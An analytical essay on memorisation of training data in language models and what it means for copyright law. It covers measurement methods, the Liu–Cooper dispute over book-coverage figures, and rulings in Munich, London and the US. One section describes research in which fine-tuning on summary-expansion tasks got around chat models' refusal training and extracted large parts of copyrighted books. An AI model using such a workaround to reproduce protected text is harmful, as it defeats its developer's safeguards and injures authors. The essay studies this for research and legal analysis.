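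A passage has too many close versions to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Sampling would work in principle, but a reliable estimate for a passage with a probability of one in 1,000 takes about 100,000 samples.

The researchers instead use a form of beam search. At each step, it extends the partial continuations by one token and keeps the 20 most likely. It then discards any finished continuation that differs from the true text by more than a set number of token edits, such as five, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. Memorised text is unusually likely, so the search tends to keep close versions of it. The total can only be too low, because the search misses some close versions and never counts one twice. The search takes about as much computation as drawing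 20 samples. In one example, its total was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

For 1.42% of Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B's probability of reproducing the passage exactly passed the cut-off of one in 1,000. The share rose to 2.57% when near matches also counted. For some passages in the study, counting near matches raised the probability from zero to more than 0.85. A model can evidently store a passage with one mistake in it and repeat that version almost every time.

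Counting near matches raised the share of *The Da Vinci Code* extractable in 100,000 tries from 12.3% to 18.7%. Near matches are also more likely than exact ones to occur by chance, so researchers need to base the threshold for them on controls scored in the same way.

### The dispute over five-word matches

Companies train chat models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, argue that this training hides memorised books without removing them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 51 of these books, the models had been fine-tuned only on novels by another author, Haruki Murakami.

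The researchers collected 100 outputs for each summary. They removed runs of five or more words that also appeared in the summary, then counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a remaining run of at least five words that matched an output. By this measure, the fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4% and no run longer than 26 words.

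A. Feder Cooper, first author of the sliding-window study, argued in September 2026 that these coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorisation. People suing AI companies, or considering it, had been asking Cooper about the paper.

Cooper first objects to the five-word minimum, since two writers can easily write the same five words independently. Fine-tuned GPT-4o had 43% coverage on *The Love Hypothesis*, a romance by Ali Hazelwood, but the longest run reported for any single output was 17 words. Of 243 results, Cooper counted 24 with coverage between 20% and 51% and no reported run longer than 20 words.

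The current version of the paper does not cite these objections, but several of its analyses are relevant to them, including one that breaks down coverage by the length of the matching run.

| Length of run | Share of covered words, fine-tuned on Murakami | Share of covered words, fine-tuned on the same author's other books |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
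| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Average coverage of a book | 48.5% | 35.2% |

These figures largely support Cooper. Average coverage is 48.5% of a book, but runs of 50 words or more make up only 5.6% of that, or under 3% of the book. For the second group, the share is about 0.6%. But a few books have a much higher share. In GPT-4o's outputs, such runs covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. The claim of extensive memorisation holds for these books even under a stricter standard than the usual 50 tokens.

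Cooper also objects that the prompts may reveal the text. Suppose a summary says "Anna leaves by the back door after supper and goes to the river with her brother Tom." If a model then writes "After supper Anna and Tom went to the river" and the book contains that sentence, the measure counts nine memorised words. The filter doesn't remove them, because the summary and the sentence share no run of five words. On average, the summaries contained 57% of the proper names in a passage and 20% of its significant words.

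Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its passage and the longest run a model produced. This is good evidence that words leaked through the summary do not explain the long runs. The evidence is much weaker for runs of five to nine words, which make up most of the coverage.

The paper also needs a control that runs the same process on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues instead compare books with outputs written for unrelated books and find an average coverage of 11.1%, nearly a third of the 35.2% average for the 30 books in the same-author experiment. The true false-positive rate could be higher, because a summary of an unrelated book cannot reveal the names and events of the book being scored.

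In another control, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories and tested it on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Coverage was 19.4%, compared with 72% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Cooper accepts that the experiment is useful because it shows that the task of expanding summaries does not by itself produce the high figures. But Liu and colleagues describe the result as near-zero extraction, and Cooper points out that 19.4% in the main experiment would count as nearly a fifth of a book memorised. Fine-tuning on real novels may also simply make a model better at writing like a novelist.

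The three companies' models had similar coverage for each book, with correlations of at least 0.90, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. Some of this agreement could come from the books' style, since any model will produce more five-word matches in plain, conventional prose. Their search for the sources of the longest runs is more informative. About 61% of those runs did not appear word for word in two large collections of web text, while 80 of the 81 books were available in pirated collections. When they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, they found far more of the runs in the web text, but 13% of those longer than 150 words were still missing.

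Cooper does not dispute that models memorise books, or that a run of 200 words is far too long to come from chance or from words in the prompt. The paper's results for Llama 3.1 405B also rest partly on very long runs. Meta released this model with and without chat training. The version without chat training reached 92% coverage and produced runs of up to 2,680 words. Coverage fell to 10–25% in the chat version, but fine-tuning on Murakami brought it back to 50–80%, so chat training had evidently left much of the memorised text in place.

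The two sides also disagree about whether the outputs could replace a book. Liu and colleagues suggest that users could extract large parts of a book with little effort instead of paying for it. Cooper estimates that their experiments cost thousands of dollars, and possibly tens of thousands, because they generated the equivalent of more than 24,000 books. The matching pieces are scattered among invented text and may be out of order, so a reader would need the original book to find and arrange them. In the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, a model reproduced most of a novel in order from its opening words.

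## How courts treat memorised lyrics and books

Most copyright lawsuits against AI companies concern either the copies developers make when they gather training data or the text and pictures their models produce. Until November 2025, courts paid little attention to the model itself, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. Then two courts ruled, a week apart, on whether a model can be a copy of works it trained on. A Munich court found that two OpenAI models contained copies of song lyrics, while a London court found that an image generator was not a copy of the photographs in its training data.

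### Nine songs and a few simple questions

In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that licenses music for German composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over nine lyrics: Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", Jan Vetter's "Junge", "36 Grad" by four co-writers, and Rolf Zuckowski's "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) gave its judgment on 11 November 2025. The published version, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), sets out the evidence in detail.

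OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on all nine lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and custom chatbots based on GPT-4o questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and "What is the chorus of [song title]?", then requested the first and second verses. They did not use web search, so the words had to come from the models.

The answers contained many mistakes. The models reproduced large parts of five songs, but only fragments of the other four, surrounded by invented lines. They reproduced four lines (15 words) of "Männer" correctly and a 25-word chorus of "36 Grad". The court examined the rhyme, rhythm and imagery of each fragment and decided that each was original enough for copyright protection.

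Both fragments are shorter than the 50 tokens (about 37 words) that researchers usually require. A 15-word match would be weak evidence of memorisation if somebody had searched hundreds of outputs for any overlap with a whole book, but it is stronger here because the question named one song and the model answered with lines from it.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the answers by repeating its questions and by telling the custom chatbots that they were lyrics experts who could reproduce any song correctly and completely. It also argued that answers with so many mistakes were inventions, not reproductions. To show how far a user can steer a chatbot, it submitted a riddle with 13 small tasks, such as naming Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. The one-word answers, strung together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA. The riddle determines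 nearly every word of the output, unlike GEMA's few simple questions, since a song title gives away very little of the lyric.

The court also ruled out chance, because the lyrics were too long and complex. A matched comparison could have given it firmer evidence. GEMA could have asked the same chatbots the same questions about 99 similar songs released after the models' training ended. If none of those answers had contained as much of the real lyric as the answer for "Männer" did, the p-value for that song would have been 1/100. The instruction to act as a lyrics expert would have applied to the unseen songs too, so this test would also have addressed the claim that the prompts provoked the output.

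### Why the court found a copy in the parameters

Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to human senses, directly or with the help of a device. OpenAI argued that its models contain no such fixation. It said that their parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training set, that nobody can identify a set of parameters that holds a particular lyric, and that the probability of a sequence of words arises only when a user enters a prompt. OpenAI also said that researchers use "memorisation" to mean only that a model can produce text identical to its training data.

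LG München I replied that the law does not require a separate, identifiable record of the work. European copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", which includes an MP3 file even though compression discards part of the recording. The court also compared the model to a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information throughout the file. It left open how memorisation works in detail and relied on the fact that the models had trained on the lyrics and could generate recognisable versions of them.

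The second requirement, that people can perceive the work, was easily met because a chatbot, a screen and a simple question were enough. The court added that a work being hard to extract does not rule out a reproduction, even if extraction takes full access to the model's parameters. This could matter for books that a model has memorised but will almost never output. The court did not have to decide such a case, because GEMA had obtained the lyrics easily.

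### Why the data-mining exception did not apply

Unless the rightsholder has opted out, European law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to find patterns, trends and correlations. OpenAI argued that the exception also covers any copies that training leaves in a model, because lawmakers had intended it to allow AI training.

The court divided the development and use of a model into three phases:

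1. The developer collects works and converts them into a format that a machine can read.
2. The developer trains the model on them.
3. Users enter prompts and receive outputs.

The data mining exception covers copies made in the first phase, because they only prepare for analysis and do not compete with the work. In the second phase, a model may extract facts about language, such as grammar and common word choices, which copyright does not protect. But these models had memorised the lyrics themselves, and those copies served no further analysis. OpenAI supported this reasoning when it called the reproduction of training text a "rare bug" that it was trying to fix, because a copy that nobody meant to make is hard to describe as one made for data mining.

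This reasoning could apply to far more than the nine songs. The court said that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all. It acknowledged proposals for a new exception that would pay authors, but said they were not existing law.

The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. That responsibility might shift to a user who provokes a reproduction, but not to one who just asks for a lyric. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose the related revenue and compensate GEMA. It rejected a separate claim that OpenAI violated the writers' personality rights by attributing the garbled lyrics to them.

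OpenAI said that no existing method could make a trained model unlearn a particular text, and asked for at least six months to comply. The court refused, because OpenAI had known about the infringements since GEMA's warning letter a year earlier, could train a new model in six months by its own estimate, and could also buy a licence.

### The appeal and the ruling against Suno

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court on 31 July 2026, when the music site laut.de reported that GEMA had won a second case (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). In that case, the Munich court that had ruled against OpenAI ruled against Suno, a US company whose AI generates songs. That ruling is not final either.

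The court's orders in LG München I (2026) are broader than those against OpenAI. They forbid Suno from storing six songs in a model's parameters in Germany, offering such a model there, or outputting altered versions of the songs. They also forbid it from copying the songs in the United States to train a music generator. The OpenAI ruling did not cover the copies made to assemble the training data.

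The evidence also differed. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. Only the music in the resulting recordings can therefore be evidence of memorisation. GEMA argued that the lyrics affect only which syllables a singer stresses, so the model could have produced a different tune.

For some songs, GEMA entered the same prompt many times and picked the recording that showed the infringement most strikingly. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt. The last column of the table shows the possible effect of this repetition if each recording had a 1% chance of resembling the original by luck. The 1% is invented because the true rate is unknown.

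| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings | Chance of at least one lucky match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 97% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 92% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 25% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 21% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 15% |
| "Mambo No. 5" | 4 | 8 | 8% |

GEMA said the other recordings infringed too, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. The share of recordings that resemble the original is therefore better evidence than the closest single match. To measure how often Suno matches a tune by chance, GEMA could have entered the lyrics, titles and styles of songs outside Suno's training data.

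### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claims about training and the model's outputs, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom.

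Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because Getty's photographs had been copied to make it, but did not claim that the finished model stored them. The judge held that a model that has never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In Munich, GEMA presented outputs that matched particular lyrics, and the court concluded that the models contained those lyrics. In London, the court did not have to decide whether the model had memorised any particular photograph. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) also notes that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the London court on technical experts.

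Extraction research shows that a general description of how a model works cannot establish what the model has stored. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist who led some of the first extraction studies, shows a training image that researchers recovered from Stable Diffusion. The model may have stored that image without storing any of Getty's. Carlini worries that lawyers cite these studies as evidence both for and against copyright infringement, although the studies were about privacy and security.

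### American courts and fair use

In the United States, the outcome depends largely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on its market. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them.

In Bartz v Anthropic, the judge accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised compressed copies of the authors' books. This did not change the result, because the authors did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot had given users infringing text. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books it had downloaded and kept, not over memorisation.

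In Kadrey v Meta, an expert used prompts designed to extract training text and could not get Meta's models to output more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Later research found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but most of a book by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. The expert's result fits the first finding but not the second, so it was weak evidence about what the models had stored.

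The Kadrey judge also rejected the idea that a model is automatically an adaptation of every book it trained on. *The rare bug is an existential threat*, a newsletter article, quotes the judge's reaction to comparing Meta's model with a book by the comedian Sarah Silverman: "That makes my head explode when I try to understand that." It makes more sense to compare one memorised book with the text the model can produce from it.

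Neither judge decided whether a model that has memorised a particular book is an unlawful copy of it. No other US court had decided that question when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, although more than a hundred copyright lawsuits over generative AI were pending. Lemley and Cooper cite two 2025 decisions in which a New York court allowed claims about the outputs of OpenAI's models to go ahead.

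Those claims could test how far the fair-use rulings depended on a lack of evidence about outputs. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quotes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper on fine-tuned models in which Liu and colleagues ask what would happen if users could easily extract large parts of a book. A developer that failed to prevent this might find it harder to argue that its model does not harm the market for the book.

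### Is a model that has memorised a book a copy of it?

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a training example if someone could reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that example. They argue that such a model is a copy of the work under copyright law from training onwards, even if no one ever extracts the work. The copy may not infringe, because fair use or a licence might permit it. The Munich court cited the essay in its findings on memorisation and chance.

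Lemley and Cooper predict that, under current law, US courts will most likely take a more practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this an unsatisfying policy and suggest changing the law. Lemley has represented AI companies, including in Bartz and Kadrey, though the article says he had no clients as of July 2026.

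The two tests can give different answers for the same book. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised over five times as much of *The Da Vinci Code* as it would reproduce within 100,000 tries. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition could cover all the memorised text, since it allows reconstruction by any means. The practical approach would count at most the text the model would reproduce within 100,000 tries, and perhaps none of it if a court thinks that making so many tries is not straightforward.

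Whether a model contains a copy of a book it has memorised affects what a court can order. Lemley told The Atlantic (*AI’s Memorization Crisis*, 2026) that he was unsure whether a model contains such a copy or only "a set of instructions" for creating one on request. If judges decide that it contains a copy, plaintiffs could ask them to order the copy destroyed. For a model that has memorised many works, that might mean retraining from scratch.

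Other writers argue that memorisation should not be decisive. One argues that AI training mostly extracts facts about language, which copyright does not protect, so the occasional memorised work should not make the whole process unlawful. Authors Alliance notes that memorisation happens in all models. If any memorisation ruled out fair use, no model trained on copyrighted works without permission could qualify. This is a good argument against condemning training as a whole, but it does little to excuse a developer whose model reproduces a particular novel.

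*How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content* (2025), from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, takes a stricter view and argues that authors should have to prove a model has memorised their particular work by producing an infringing output. Showing that all models memorise something would not be enough. This requirement would prevent weak claims based on averages, but it would also exclude strong statistical evidence that a model has memorised a work it almost never outputs.

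### What a score could prove in court

In the Munich case and the two California cases, the evidence about memorisation was what the models did or did not produce. It did not include influence scores or comparisons between models trained with and without a work.

The Munich court said that when the training data are unknown, researchers can look for memorisation by measuring how certain a model is of its output. One such measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict. Low perplexity alone is not enough to show memorisation, and a matched comparison would be needed to rule out common phrases. The judgment limits the use of simple prompts to cases in which the training data are known, although *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) suggests that such prompts would have been enough even without that knowledge.

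A memorisation score is better suited to showing whether a model does well on a work because it was trained on it. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and the court named such repetition as a probable cause of memorisation. A useful score would therefore compare models trained with every copy of the lyric to models trained with none.

Only the developer could make this comparison for a large commercial model. Training a smaller model on the same data would be cheaper, but it might memorise less. For most claimants, a matched comparison using the finished model is more realistic. The best measure of how strongly the model has memorised a work is then the number of tries needed to extract a stated amount of text.

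Scores could also help show what a developer knew. LG München I found OpenAI at least negligent because it must have known about memorisation since 2021. The company had confirmed that more than 600 passages in that year's GPT-2 extraction study came from the training data, and one of the study's researchers worked for OpenAI. This showed that the company knew about the general risk, but not that it knew GPT-4 had memorised "Atemlos". If a developer's own tests had flagged a particular song before release, a claimant would have much stronger evidence of knowledge.

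No score can measure harm to the market for a work. A model might memorise an out-of-print novel that nobody wants to buy, or a lyric that fans can read free on a licensed website. It might also damage an author's sales without memorising a sentence of the author's work. The judge in Kadrey thought that a flood of competing AI-generated books could be the most serious harm to authors, but found that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of it. They would need evidence about sales, licences and what readers buy instead to prove that harm.
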